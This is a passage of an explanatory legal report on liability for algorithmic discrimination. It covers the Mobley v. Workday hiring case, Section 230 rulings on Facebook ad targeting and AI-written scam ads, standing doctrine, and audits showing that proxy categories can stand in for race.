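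Chang would draw the line more narrowly, treating the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow its ratings but not if they weigh them as one consideration among several. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of delegating a decision, but it is harder to apply in a large lawsuit. Recruiters at one company may accept the ratings without question while those at another never look at them, so a court might have to examine each employer separately, as Workday has since argued.

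Some plaintiffs have avoided the question of agency. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, under consumer-reporting laws, including the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. They allege that the company compiled reports on them without their knowledge. This claim does not require them to show that Eightfold made any hiring decisions.

### Why the vendor's intent does not matter

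A vendor that counts as an employer has an employer's duties, including the duty not to use screening methods with unjustified unequal effects. Mobley therefore does not have to prove that Workday wanted to exclude anyone or knew it was doing so. His aiding and abetting claim failed on the same facts, partly because it requires knowledge.

A company accused of aiding discrimination is often protected if it did not know about the discrimination. An agent accused of disparate impact is not, because the plaintiff only has to show the effect and what caused it. Even if an AI tool is "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics", as Workday has said of its own tools, it can still disadvantage older people, for instance by undervaluing experience with outdated software.

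If a law forbids only intentional discrimination, a vendor that counts as an agent must still have discriminated intentionally to be liable. Mobley's case therefore depends on courts continuing to allow disparate-impact claims, whatever federal agencies now do about them.

### The age collective

On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, in which people with similar claims may join if they choose to. By then four more people over 40 had joined Mobley. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she applied a lenient standard, close to the one for a motion to dismiss, because the only immediate consequence was that other applicants would be notified of the suit. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020, if three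 things are true:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

The definition excludes applicants screened only by an employer's own criteria. Lin wrote that in those cases Workday would be no different from an Excel spreadsheet. Members did not have to show they were qualified for the jobs, because their alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms.

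Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday" during the period and that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. That figure counts rejections of applicants of any age, for any reason, including by employers that had switched the AI features off, though Chang describes the collective as comprising about that many applications. Lin called the figure a rough estimate that ignored the limits in the collective's definition. She added that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from learning about the case. In July 2025 she extended the collective to two features, Spotlight and Fetch, that Workday had acquired by buying HiredScore.

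Workday found weaknesses in the plaintiffs' evidence. Mobley testified that he had records or memories of only about 20 of his applications, and several other plaintiffs admitted applying for jobs they were not qualified for. At the start of the case, Lin had compared Mobley's record to a single employer turning away more than 100 qualified applicants like him. That comparison is generous to Mobley, because his rejections could all come from one weakness in his resume, while 100 different applicants would have different resumes. The plaintiffs will need statistics showing that the tools give older applicants lower ratings than younger ones with similar qualifications.

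### The 2026 rulings

Workday's strongest legal argument against the collective is that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over unequal effects. The federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held this, but Lin had followed a 2017 decision from her own district that went the other way. Workday argued that this decision could not stand after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts must defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Lin rejected the argument on March 6, 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). She held that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference and that the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants are covered was persuasive anyway.

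In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summarized the March order as "not much, carry on". That fairly describes what changed, but the collective consists entirely of age claims, which would fail if the Ninth Circuit sided with the appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta. Only the claims based on race, sex and disability would be left, along with any under California law. Workday asked Lin to let it appeal this question immediately, but in July she refused because an early appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation" (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

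In March, Lin dismissed the plaintiffs' claims under California's employment statute because they had not tied the alleged discrimination to California. The plaintiffs replied that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, and on June 22 she let the claims proceed. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed because the California Supreme Court held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. Since October 2025, California's regulations have also explicitly defined an agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, on the employer's behalf, including through an automated system.

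On June 1 a judge ruled against the plaintiffs, holding that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over. In January, Lin had said that the plaintiffs' lawyers seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. That could matter because a court has to be satisfied with the lawyers before it certifies a class. The plaintiffs asked the court to certify one in September, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

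Workday opposed that request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The company describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

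If that is right, the plaintiffs' personal accounts cannot show whether the software caused their rejections. Most applications fail at any employer, and a biased tool might lower an older applicant's chance of an interview from 6% to 4%, a difference that only data on many applicants would reveal. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that their expert did not analyze age or give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She applied a lenient standard in 2025, but at this stage she has to look at the evidence.

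### Can an employer control software it cannot inspect?

If the case reaches an appeals court, the judges will have to decide what "agent" means, since the statutes do not define it. The Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992) that when Congress uses an established common-law term without defining it, courts should normally give it its common-law meaning. The usual source is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It sets out three main requirements:

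- **Assent:** the employer shows that it wants the company to act for it, and the company agrees.
- **Acting on another's behalf:** the company does the work for the employer.
- **Control:** the employer has the right to direct the company's work.

In 2024, Lin used the question other appeals courts had asked, whether the employers had delegated a function that employers traditionally perform, instead of going through this list. The two tests could give different answers because they treat control differently. Workday's customers cannot see how its models weigh a resume or tell Workday to weigh resumes differently while it works. Lin cited the lack of tight control as a reason *Miller* did not protect Workday, but under the common-law test it is a reason to call Workday an independent contractor rather than an agent.

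Chang replies that an employer needs only a right of control, even if it rarely uses it. Under the *Restatement*, someone can be an agent even if the principal (the person the agent acts for) has no right to control the agent's professional judgment. A lawyer, for example, is the client's agent even though the client usually cannot control how the lawyer reads a contract. By the same reasoning, employers keep enough control over Workday because they can cancel the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results, and overrule any rating. Chang also cites a federal appeals court that described the control needed for agency as "minimal".

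This answers the objection that employers cannot inspect the system, since many principals do not understand their agents' work. It is less convincing on whether employers control Workday at all. A company that uses Microsoft Word can also cancel its subscription, turn features off and ignore the spelling suggestions. If those powers were enough, every software vendor would be under its customers' control, and the control requirement would not distinguish agents from toolmakers. Chang's essay in fact distinguishes them by how much weight the software has in the decision.

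Controlling a product is also different from controlling the company that made it. A principal can give an agent new instructions as the work goes on. An employer that changes a setting controls the software, but Workday may have no duty to do anything the employer asks. Workday said in its 2025 brief that it sells a product customers use as they choose and does not perform a service on their behalf. Workday thus contested the "on behalf" requirement, which Chang treats as uncontested.

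The plaintiffs have a good answer. Workday hosts its customers' applicant data and runs the software continuously, so it has more to do with each hiring decision than a company that sells a copy of a program. Workday's argument is also hard to sustain, because the more it emphasizes that customers configure everything, the more control it concedes they have. The contracts may settle the point by showing what customers can require Workday to do. If they can require very little, Lin's delegation test will be a much safer basis for the plaintiffs than Chang's version of the common law.

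Vendors also object that this kind of liability would cripple the software industry. Chang answers that staffing agencies have faced it for decades and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. The comparison with staffing agencies is imperfect, because Workday says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software, and a flaw in one model could expose it to claims from applicants across all of them. But Workday can fix such a flaw once, while its customers may not even be able to find it.

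### Why ad platforms are a worse fit

Suppose an employer advertises a job on Facebook and screens the applicants with Workday. Employers have always rejected applicants themselves, so it makes sense to say that the employer has delegated this task to Workday. Choosing which readers see an ad was never the employer's own task in the same way, because newspapers and broadcasters distributed the ads.

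The two companies also serve their customers differently. A screening tool ranks one employer's applicants for that employer, whereas Facebook's delivery auction chooses among competing advertisers, so it is hard to call Facebook the agent of any one of them. Targeting is closer to a service for a single customer, but the advertiser picks the ages and genders, and Facebook applies them. Under Lin's test, that makes targeting look like the spreadsheet, whose vendor is not an agent.

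The Unruh Act covers all businesses, so Liapes did not need an agent theory, but Mobley first has to show that Workday counts as an employer.

An ad platform might instead count as an employment agency, the theory that failed against Workday. Lin noted that Mobley had not accused Workday of bringing job listings to people's attention, which a platform does when it shows job ads. But she also quoted the 1970 ruling about a newspaper's job columns, under which an employment agency must be engaged in finding workers "to a significant degree". A website devoted to job listings might meet that standard, but Facebook probably would not, because it shows ads for everything from bridal shops to life insurance.

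## When does Section 230 or lack of standing end the case?

Two objections can end even a strong discrimination case against an ad platform before anyone examines its software. One is that Section 230 protects the platform because others supplied the ads. The other is that the plaintiff lacks standing because she cannot show that missing an ad harmed her. Facebook raised both objections against Rosemarie Vargas, the New York renter, and against Samantha Liapes, and the appeals courts rejected them in both cases.

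### The three-part test

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 in response to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. Prodigy had deleted some offensive posts from its message boards, and the judge reasoned that this made it a publisher, liable for a libel it had failed to delete. A rival, CompuServe, had won a similar case because it had no chance to review what it carried. Prodigy received more than 60,000 messages a day and could not check them all, so the ruling gave it a reason to stop deleting anything. Section 230 lets services moderate what users post without becoming liable for whatever they miss.

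Most of the rulings on Facebook's ads apply a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). Section 230 protects a company if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the company provide or use an interactive computer service? Nearly every website and app qualifies.
2. Does the plaintiff's claim treat it as a publisher or speaker? Judges look at the duty that the company allegedly broke. A duty to review, edit or remove what users post is a publisher's duty.
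3. Did somebody else provide the information?

The third question is difficult because the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. An ad can therefore have two providers, the landlord who wrote it and the website that helped develop it, and Section 230 does not protect the website from liability for its own contribution.

### Roommates.com

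The leading decision on what counts as developing is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). The website matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one, and it had about 150,000 active listings. New subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then what they would accept in a roommate on the same three points. Two fair housing groups sued. Eleven judges heard the case instead of the usual three, and the majority considered the website's features separately:

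- The company had written the questions and the possible answers, so these were its own content and Section 230 did not apply to them.
- Subscribers supplied the answers on their profile pages, but they had to pick them from the company's menus or they could not use the site. The majority held that this made the company a developer of the answers, at least in part.
- The company used the answers to decide who saw which listings. Parents, for example, got no emails about rooms whose owners had ruled out children. The majority compared this to a real estate broker who refuses to show a client certain homes because he is gay or has children, and held that Section 230 did not protect it.
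- Subscribers could also describe themselves in a blank box headed "Additional Comments". Some asked for white roommates, and one was "NOT looking for black muslims". The company published the comments as written and had not suggested what to say, so Section 230 did protect it here.

The majority drew the material contribution test from this, under which a website develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". A search engine does not do so when somebody uses it to look for a "white roommate", because it is a neutral tool that adds nothing to what makes the search unlawful. An editor who corrects a user's spelling does not do so either. But an editor who deletes the "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" makes the message libelous himself. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that websites should win close cases, because they would otherwise face "death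 by ten thousand duck-bites".

Three judges dissented in part. Judge Margaret McKeown argued that the majority had confused whether the website broke housing law with whether Section 230 protects it. In her view, sorting and searching what users supply is the core function of interactive websites, and Congress meant to protect it even when a business could not lawfully do the same thing offline.

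A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to show that somebody broke the law. The fair housing groups that sued Roommate.com in 2003 lost on this point. When the case went back to the trial court, the judge held that the company's matching system broke federal and California housing law and ordered the company to stop. The Ninth Circuit threw out that order in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com, LLC* (2012). The Fair Housing Act covers the sale or rental of a "dwelling", which the court read to mean a complete living unit, not a bedroom in a shared apartment. A broader reading would have meant that a woman could not insist on a female roommate, and it would have raised constitutional problems, because people have a right to choose their intimate associations. Since it is lawful to choose a roommate by sex, the court held that it is lawful to help people do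 so.

### Craigslist and *Dyroff*

Three weeks before the first *Roommates.com* decision, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled for Craigslist in *Chicago Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law v. Craigslist* (2008). Landlords had posted ads with phrases such as "no minorities" and "no children" on the site, which received more than 30 million new notices a month and had fewer than 30 employees. A newspaper that printed those ads would have broken the Fair Housing Act. But Judge Frank Easterbrook held that Section 230 barred the claim against Craigslist because the claim treated the site as the publisher of other people's words.

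The Act also forbids causing someone else to publish a discriminatory ad, and the committee argued that Craigslist had done that. Easterbrook replied that Craigslist had caused the ads only in the sense that it gave people a place to post them, and that phone companies and computer makers had caused them in the same sense. Nothing in the service induced landlords to state a discriminatory preference. The committee could still sue the landlords, who had put their preferences in writing.

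The two decisions are compatible, even though Craigslist won and Roommates.com lost. Craigslist offered landlords roughly what Roommates.com offered in its comments box, but had no questionnaire or filter.

In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the Ninth Circuit extended Section 230's protection to algorithms. Experience Project was a website where anonymous users discussed any topic in groups. The site recommended groups based partly on what users had posted and emailed them when somebody replied. Wesley Greer used it to find a heroin dealer, bought heroin that contained fentanyl, and died. His mother sued, and the court ruled for the company because recommendations and notifications help users communicate and are not content in themselves. *Dyroff* is a useful precedent for Facebook, whose delivery algorithm also chooses which messages from other people each user sees.

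### Facebook's three arguments in *Vargas*

Landlords wrote the ads that Vargas says she missed, just as they wrote the ads on Craigslist. But Facebook, like Roommates.com, supplied menus for filtering the audience. In 2023, two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook if her allegations were true. The third thought she lacked standing and did not discuss Section 230. The majority wrote that Facebook had created the categories, decided who belonged in them, and given housing advertisers simple menus for excluding the people in them. Facebook argued that its case differed from *Roommates.com* in three ways.

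It pointed out that Roommates.com had made users declare their traits, whereas Facebook did not make users say whether they had children. The judges replied that Facebook does require everyone's age and gender and that its algorithms worked out the rest. They thought this made Facebook more of a developer than Roommates.com, because it could discover things users had not meant to reveal. This is convincing about the categories, because if Vargas never told Facebook she was a single parent, Facebook must have produced that label. But the judges did not explain how labeling Vargas helps to develop a landlord's ad, which is the information Facebook publishes.

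Facebook also argued that its tools did not require anyone to discriminate, since advertisers could choose not to use any of the categories. The judges called this at most a weak distinction from Roommates.com, because that site's users could also choose an answer that excluded nobody, such as "Straight or gay".

Finally, Facebook argued that its tools were neutral because it offered them to all advertisers and many of their uses are legal. This argument matters most for general-purpose tools, and the judges conceded that it had some force, since Roommates.com dealt only with housing. They rejected it because Facebook allegedly promoted its tools to the housing industry through its "success stories". They held that a discriminatory tool "offered specifically and knowingly to housing advertisers" does not become neutral merely because other advertisers can use it too.

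The promotion mattered because the same filter can be lawful or unlawful depending on what the ad is for. Federal law generally lets a bridal shop hide its ads from men, but it does not let a landlord do so. A company that offers the filter to everybody has therefore not obviously contributed to anything illegal. But if it seeks out landlords as customers and gives them the filter, it has supplied the filter for a use the law forbids.

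The success stories are modest evidence, though. They suggest that Facebook wanted landlords' business, but the judges did not say that the stories advised anyone to exclude families. A provider that had never advertised to landlords would have a better argument that its tool was neutral. The judges did not say whether merely knowing that landlords used the filter would defeat that argument.

The decision is also an unpublished memorandum, which is not precedent under the circuit's rules. Lawyers can cite it for its reasoning, but judges in later cases do not have to follow it.

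### What *Liapes* says about requiring a criterion

The California Court of Appeal nevertheless relied on *Vargas* three months later, when it ruled for Liapes. It also addressed a passage in *Roommates.com* that favors Facebook. The majority there wrote that a housing website whose users could set their own criteria to block emails from people of a particular race or sex would keep its protection "so long as it does not require the use of discriminatory criteria". Facebook did not require advertisers to narrow its default audience of everyone aged 18 and over.

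The Court of Appeal emphasized the word "require" and found that Facebook required the use of age and gender, because users have to state both to join and advertisers have to set both for every ad. On this reading, a service requires a discriminatory criterion if it makes people use the criterion, even if one option is "all".

That reading is generous to plaintiffs. An advertiser who leaves the gender menu on "all" has not excluded anybody. In *Roommates.com*, the required questions were arguably illegal in themselves, because a broker may not ask a home seeker certain things, whereas a social network may ask for a birth date. If Facebook lost its protection only because the field was required, it could regain that protection by making the gender menu optional, which would do little to change who sees insurance ads.

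The judges had a better reason for their conclusion in Liapes's allegation that Facebook's own algorithms used age and gender to choose recipients even when the advertiser had excluded nobody. If that is true, Facebook did much more than offer a framework that advertisers could use well or badly. The judges distinguished *Dyroff* on similar grounds, because Experience Project based its recommendations on what users had typed into blank boxes and did not require them to disclose a protected trait.

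### Steering as the source of the harm

In the case about college ads in Washington, D.C., Judge Yvonne Williams rejected Meta's Section 230 defense without asking whether Meta had helped develop the ads. She followed a colleague's earlier ruling that Section 230 covers only harms that arise from particular content supplied by third parties. The Equal Rights Center objected to Meta's steering the colleges' ads by race, not to anything in the ads, and Williams found that the alleged harm came only from the steering. She held that Section 230 does not cover a claim merely because there would have been nothing to steer without the ads.

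Williams relied partly on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat feature that let users display their speed on a photo or video. The Ninth Circuit let that case proceed because the alleged danger came from Snap's feature and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

This describes discriminatory ad delivery more naturally than *Vargas* does, because it does not depend on the idea that a company develops an ad by choosing who sees it. However, Meta had not argued that the earlier D.C. ruling was wrong, so Williams did not have to defend it. Both decisions come from trial judges, so other courts are free to disagree with them.

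### Is choosing the audience just publishing?

Eric Goldman and the Copia Institute, a think tank connected with the technology blog Techdirt, have objected that rulings like *Liapes* erode protection for all publishing. Every publisher decides what to show and to whom. Search engines, news feeds and newsletters do this too, and many of them consider age, sex or location. If showing content selectively makes a service its co-developer, very few modern websites would keep any protection. Lawyers could also avoid Section 230 by recasting complaints about content as complaints about its distribution.

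The Ninth Circuit largely accepts this argument for ordinary recommendations. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), two women from Myanmar's Rohingya minority sought at least $150 billion, alleging that Facebook's algorithm had spread hateful posts that incited attacks on their villages. According to the complaint, the algorithm boosted posts that got strong reactions, and users learned to write more of them. The court ruled for Meta in April, holding that matching users with content is publishing, even if the users did not ask for it. It also found that Meta had not contributed to what made the posts unlawful, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that its algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others.

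Unlike *Vargas*, this decision is binding precedent in the Ninth Circuit, and it makes claims about ad delivery harder to bring there. But the Rohingya plaintiffs had to rely on what the posts said, because the posts allegedly incited the violence, whereas Liapes does not object to what the insurance ads said. If her allegations are true, the conduct was unlawful because Facebook itself used age and gender to choose the audience. *Roommates.com* also remains binding, and in that case the court denied protection to a search and email system that filtered listings by protected traits.

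Federal judges in California could therefore reasonably let Section 230 protect an algorithm that learns what people click on and happens to favor men, but not one that uses gender as an input. That distinction would be close to the one discrimination law draws between neutral rules and explicit classifications. It would also answer much of the objection, because a newsletter or search engine would lose protection only if it sorted people by a protected trait in a way that a civil rights law forbids. But some ordinary services would still be exposed. For example, a video site that uses viewers' ages to choose recommendations could face a claim under California's Unruh Act, and Section 230 might not end it.

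All three judges in *Doe 1* also wrote or joined opinions arguing that their court has read Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon thinks that a company recommending posts acts more like a matchmaker or direct marketer than a publisher. She pointed to *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit allowed a suit over the death of a ten-year-old girl. TikTok had recommended videos of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves. The Third Circuit reasoned that these recommendations were TikTok's own speech, not "information provided by another", because the Supreme Court had treated platforms' choices about what to display as their own expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

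If other courts adopted that reasoning, Section 230 would hardly protect ad delivery, although platforms could then argue that the First Amendment does. The Rohingya plaintiffs asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear their case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. For now the older rule stands. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), another unpublished decision, three Ninth Circuit judges held on November 3 that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff*. They applied *Dyroff* to bar a sex-trafficking victim's claim that Instagram's algorithms had connected traffickers with vulnerable people.

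### Scam ads and AI-written text

Courts treat a platform differently when it helps write the ad. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that ads on Facebook and Instagram lured them into WhatsApp groups, where scammers talked them into buying shares in the Chinese company China Liberal Education. The shares fell from $7.90 to 15 cents, and the investors say they lost more than $300 million. Some of the ads showed Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America analyst, apparently offering stock tips. The scammers allegedly used Meta's tools to produce at least 86 versions of these ads.

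Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case against Meta on March 24, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of his order. Two of Meta's tools chose an ad's format and recombined the advertiser's pictures and text. A third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and make new images. When a Reuters journalist tested it by asking for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns", it produced versions of that line and also new ones, such as an invitation to start earning "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg reasoned that the scammers had provided the inspiration but Meta had created the words. He concluded that if Meta's tool wrote some of the false statements, Meta had contributed materially to what made the ads illegal.

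Seeborg also held that the investors had adequately alleged that Meta knowingly helped the scammers. He wrote that the ads were so absurd that a jury could infer that Meta recognized the fraud when it reviewed them. Meta replied that software does most of the reviewing, but he found this irrelevant because Meta had chosen to use software. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that this penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of no review. She has a point, because Prodigy was in the same position in 1995, when it became liable because it had tried to check some of its messages.

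Meta won the other scam-ad rulings of 2026 described in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog:

- On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved a similar scam. Those plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Following *Dyroff*, he held that the tools were "content neutral on their own".
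- On June 11 he dismissed *Bouck* as well. A federal statute bars large class actions under state law over false statements connected with buying or selling securities. As Seeborg explained in the Northern District of California's *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the investors had beaten Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, and this argument brought their case within the statute. He left them free to sue again on a different basis.
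- On July 17 another judge in the same district dismissed two more suits for the same reason.

An earlier suit, by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, survived a similar Section 230 defense in 2024 and had reached the evidence-gathering stage by this year, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

*Suddeth* and *Vargas* can be reconciled, although the judge in *Suddeth* called Meta's promotion tools neutral and the judges in *Vargas* refused to say the same of its targeting tools. *Suddeth* concerned scam ads, which were equally fraudulent whoever saw them. In a discrimination case like *Vargas*, the plaintiff claims that the choice of audience is itself illegal.

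The investors in *Bouck* also claimed discrimination, alleging that Meta's tools had shown them ads featuring people of their own race or national origin to make them more likely to fall for the scam. Seeborg dismissed this claim in March because California's Unruh Act forbids excluding people, and these investors complained of being included. He refused to read *Liapes* as a general ban on targeting by protected traits. That limits *Liapes* somewhat, though a trial judge's view of state law does not bind California's courts.

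The March reasoning in *Bouck* could still matter to landlords and the companies that serve them. If a landlord types "quiet building" into an ad tool and the tool's AI writes "perfect for couples without kids", it is hard to call her the only author of a line she never asked for. The company that runs the tool could not easily compare itself to Craigslist, and the Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory ads does not require proof of a motive.

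### Who can sue over an ad she never saw?

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury of her own that she can trace to the defendant. People who miss an ad because of a hidden filter have trouble showing this, since they usually do not know the ad existed.

Vargas looked for an apartment in Manhattan from August 2018 to April 2019, but her searches on Facebook Marketplace turned up no ads for Manhattan apartments. In early 2019 she and a white friend sat side by side and searched with the same criteria, and the friend got more housing ads, in places that Vargas preferred. The trial judge dismissed her case because she had not identified any specific ad that she missed, or shown that the ads her friend saw were paid ads, the only kind that advertisers could target.

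On appeal, two of the judges ruled that she had standing. They reasoned that she could not be expected to name the ads, because her complaint was that Facebook had hidden them from her. They also found it plausible that at least one of the ads was paid, given how much paid advertising Facebook carries. If she could not prove this later, she would lose on the merits, not for lack of standing. The two judges cited *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Supreme Court let a Black woman sue a company that had told her it had no apartments available while telling a white man that it did.

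Judge John Owens disagreed. He thought Vargas had to make it plausible that at least one housing advertiser had used Facebook's tools to exclude her. She had named no such advertiser, and she had not ruled out the simpler explanation that nobody was advertising a suitable apartment on Facebook. He also noted that Facebook labels paid ads "Sponsored", so her friend could have identified them. This is a fair criticism of the complaint, but it does not explain why two people sitting together with the same search criteria got different results, which is at least some evidence that Facebook treated them differently.

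Neuhtah Opiotennione, an early plaintiff in the *Vargas* case, had better evidence in a separate suit, but she lost. At 55, she sued several property management companies that had advertised apartments around Washington, D.C., on Facebook only to people aged 50 and under. She could name both the advertisers and the setting that had excluded her. In March 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, held in *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management* that she lacked standing. According to internetcases' *Did Facebook ads targeted at people under 50 unlawfully discriminate*, the judges found that the companies had not denied her housing or misled her. She also could not show that she would have seen the ads without the age limit, because Facebook's algorithm uses many factors to select who sees an ad. The judges rejected her claim of stigma because the exclusion had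 not affected her personally.

Facebook's delivery algorithm therefore helped the advertisers defend their choice of audience. Suppose a landlord selects an audience of 500,000 people, none over 50, and buys 50,000 showings of her ad, each to a different person. A typical member of the audience has a one in ten chance of seeing the ad, and people over 50 have none. The Fourth Circuit in effect held that losing such a chance is not a concrete injury. In the Workday case, Judge Rita Lin treated having to compete for jobs on unequal terms as an injury, even for people who might not have been hired anyway. But those people had applied for the jobs, while Opiotennione never had contact with the advertisers.

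*Vargas* is not precedent, so courts do not have to reconcile it with *Opiotennione*. A plaintiff with facts like Opiotennione's would do better in federal court in California than in Maryland, though she might still lose.

She might do better still in a state court, because the federal rules on standing do not apply there. Liapes's lawyers had brought the same claims in federal court, which dismissed the case. In the state case, the Court of Appeal asked whether Liapes had dealt with Facebook and had personally experienced the discrimination. It found that she had, because she used Facebook, wanted life insurance, and would have qualified for policies whose ads Facebook did not show her. Insurance offers can change or expire, so people who see them first have an advantage.

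State and D.C. rules also affect whether organizations can sue. The D.C. consumer protection law lets a public interest group sue on behalf of a class of consumers, so the Equal Rights Center did not need to find a particular Black user who had missed a particular ad. California is stricter, and a fair housing group there cannot sue under the Unruh Act merely because it spent money investigating discrimination. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit accepted that kind of spending as a basis for the fair housing groups to sue Roommates.com. But in 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, the Supreme Court held that an organization cannot get standing just by spending money to oppose what the defendant does. Federal judges are now likely to scrutinize such groups' standing much more closely.

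### The cases now

Section 230 has also become less useful for ending cases early in the Ninth Circuit. The *Roommates.com* majority had written that the statute should spare websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". But on August 10, 2026, the court ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to apply Section 230 in a suit by state attorneys general over features that allegedly hook children on Facebook and Instagram. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the judges held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not provide immunity from being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the ruling will make it harder for services of all sizes to end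 lawsuits over user speech. A platform that loses a Section 230 argument in a federal trial court in the circuit may now have to gather evidence and even go through a trial before it can appeal, which gives it a stronger reason to settle.

The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Vargas* in October 2023, and none of its judges asked for a vote. In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal, and the case appeared headed for discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, according to Law360's *Rosemarie Vargas, et al v. Facebook, Inc*. *Liapes* returned to the trial court in San Mateo County. Neither case has a reported judgment on whether Facebook discriminated.

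## Did removing the targeting options stop the discrimination?

Removing the options stopped landlords and employers from excluding people on Facebook by ticking a box, but their ads could still reach very unequal audiences. Advertisers could target people using other data that correlated with race or sex, and Facebook's delivery algorithm skewed who saw job and housing ads even when the advertiser excluded nobody.

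Outside researchers have studied both problems since 2018, mostly by buying ads and checking who saw them. Meta has changed its system since most of these audits, so those published before 2025 do not describe how the platform works now. Because the researchers used their own ads, their results show how Facebook handled those ads, but not how often real landlords excluded anyone before or after Meta removed a given targeting option.

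### Other data that stand in for race

After ProPublica's first article, Facebook banned targeting by "ethnic affinity" in housing, job and credit ads. Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, looked for ways around the ban without running any ads. To find other categories that correlated with race, they uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose registration records state their race, and used the audience size estimates in Facebook's ad tool to check roughly how many people on each list fell into each category.

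Some of the remaining categories identified Black voters almost as well as the banned "African American affinity" label. Black voters were 7.06 times as likely as other voters to have that label, 6.44 times as likely to have the label "very liberal", and 4.91 times as likely to have an interest in online games. Advertisers could also use the remaining categories to exclude Black users. Black voters were less than a fifth as likely as others to have the label "very conservative", so a landlord who advertised only to very conservative users would have reached few Black renters.

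Those categories came from a fixed list of about 1,100. Advertisers could also type in any of several hundred thousand interests, such as a magazine or a website. Of the users whom Facebook listed as interested in BlackNews.com, 89% had the African American affinity label, compared with 16% of its American users overall. Advertisers did not need to know such substitutes in advance, because Facebook suggested related interests. By following these suggestions, the researchers got in six steps from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, to "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95% conservative.

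Banning targeting categories also doesn't prevent discrimination through uploaded lists. An advertiser can pick 10,000 people of one race from public voter records and upload only their names and contact details, so Facebook never receives their race. In 2018, eight states included race in those records. When Speicher and colleagues uploaded lists like this, Facebook matched about two thirds of the people to active accounts. By Facebook's estimates, 91.4% of the matched people on the women's list were women, and 82.5% of those on the Black voters' list had the African American affinity label.

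Facebook's lookalike tool then made such lists much bigger. From a list of 10,000 Black voters, it produced an audience of about 4.2 million users. The affinity label was 5.24 times as common in that audience as among all American users, compared with 5.52 times in the original list.

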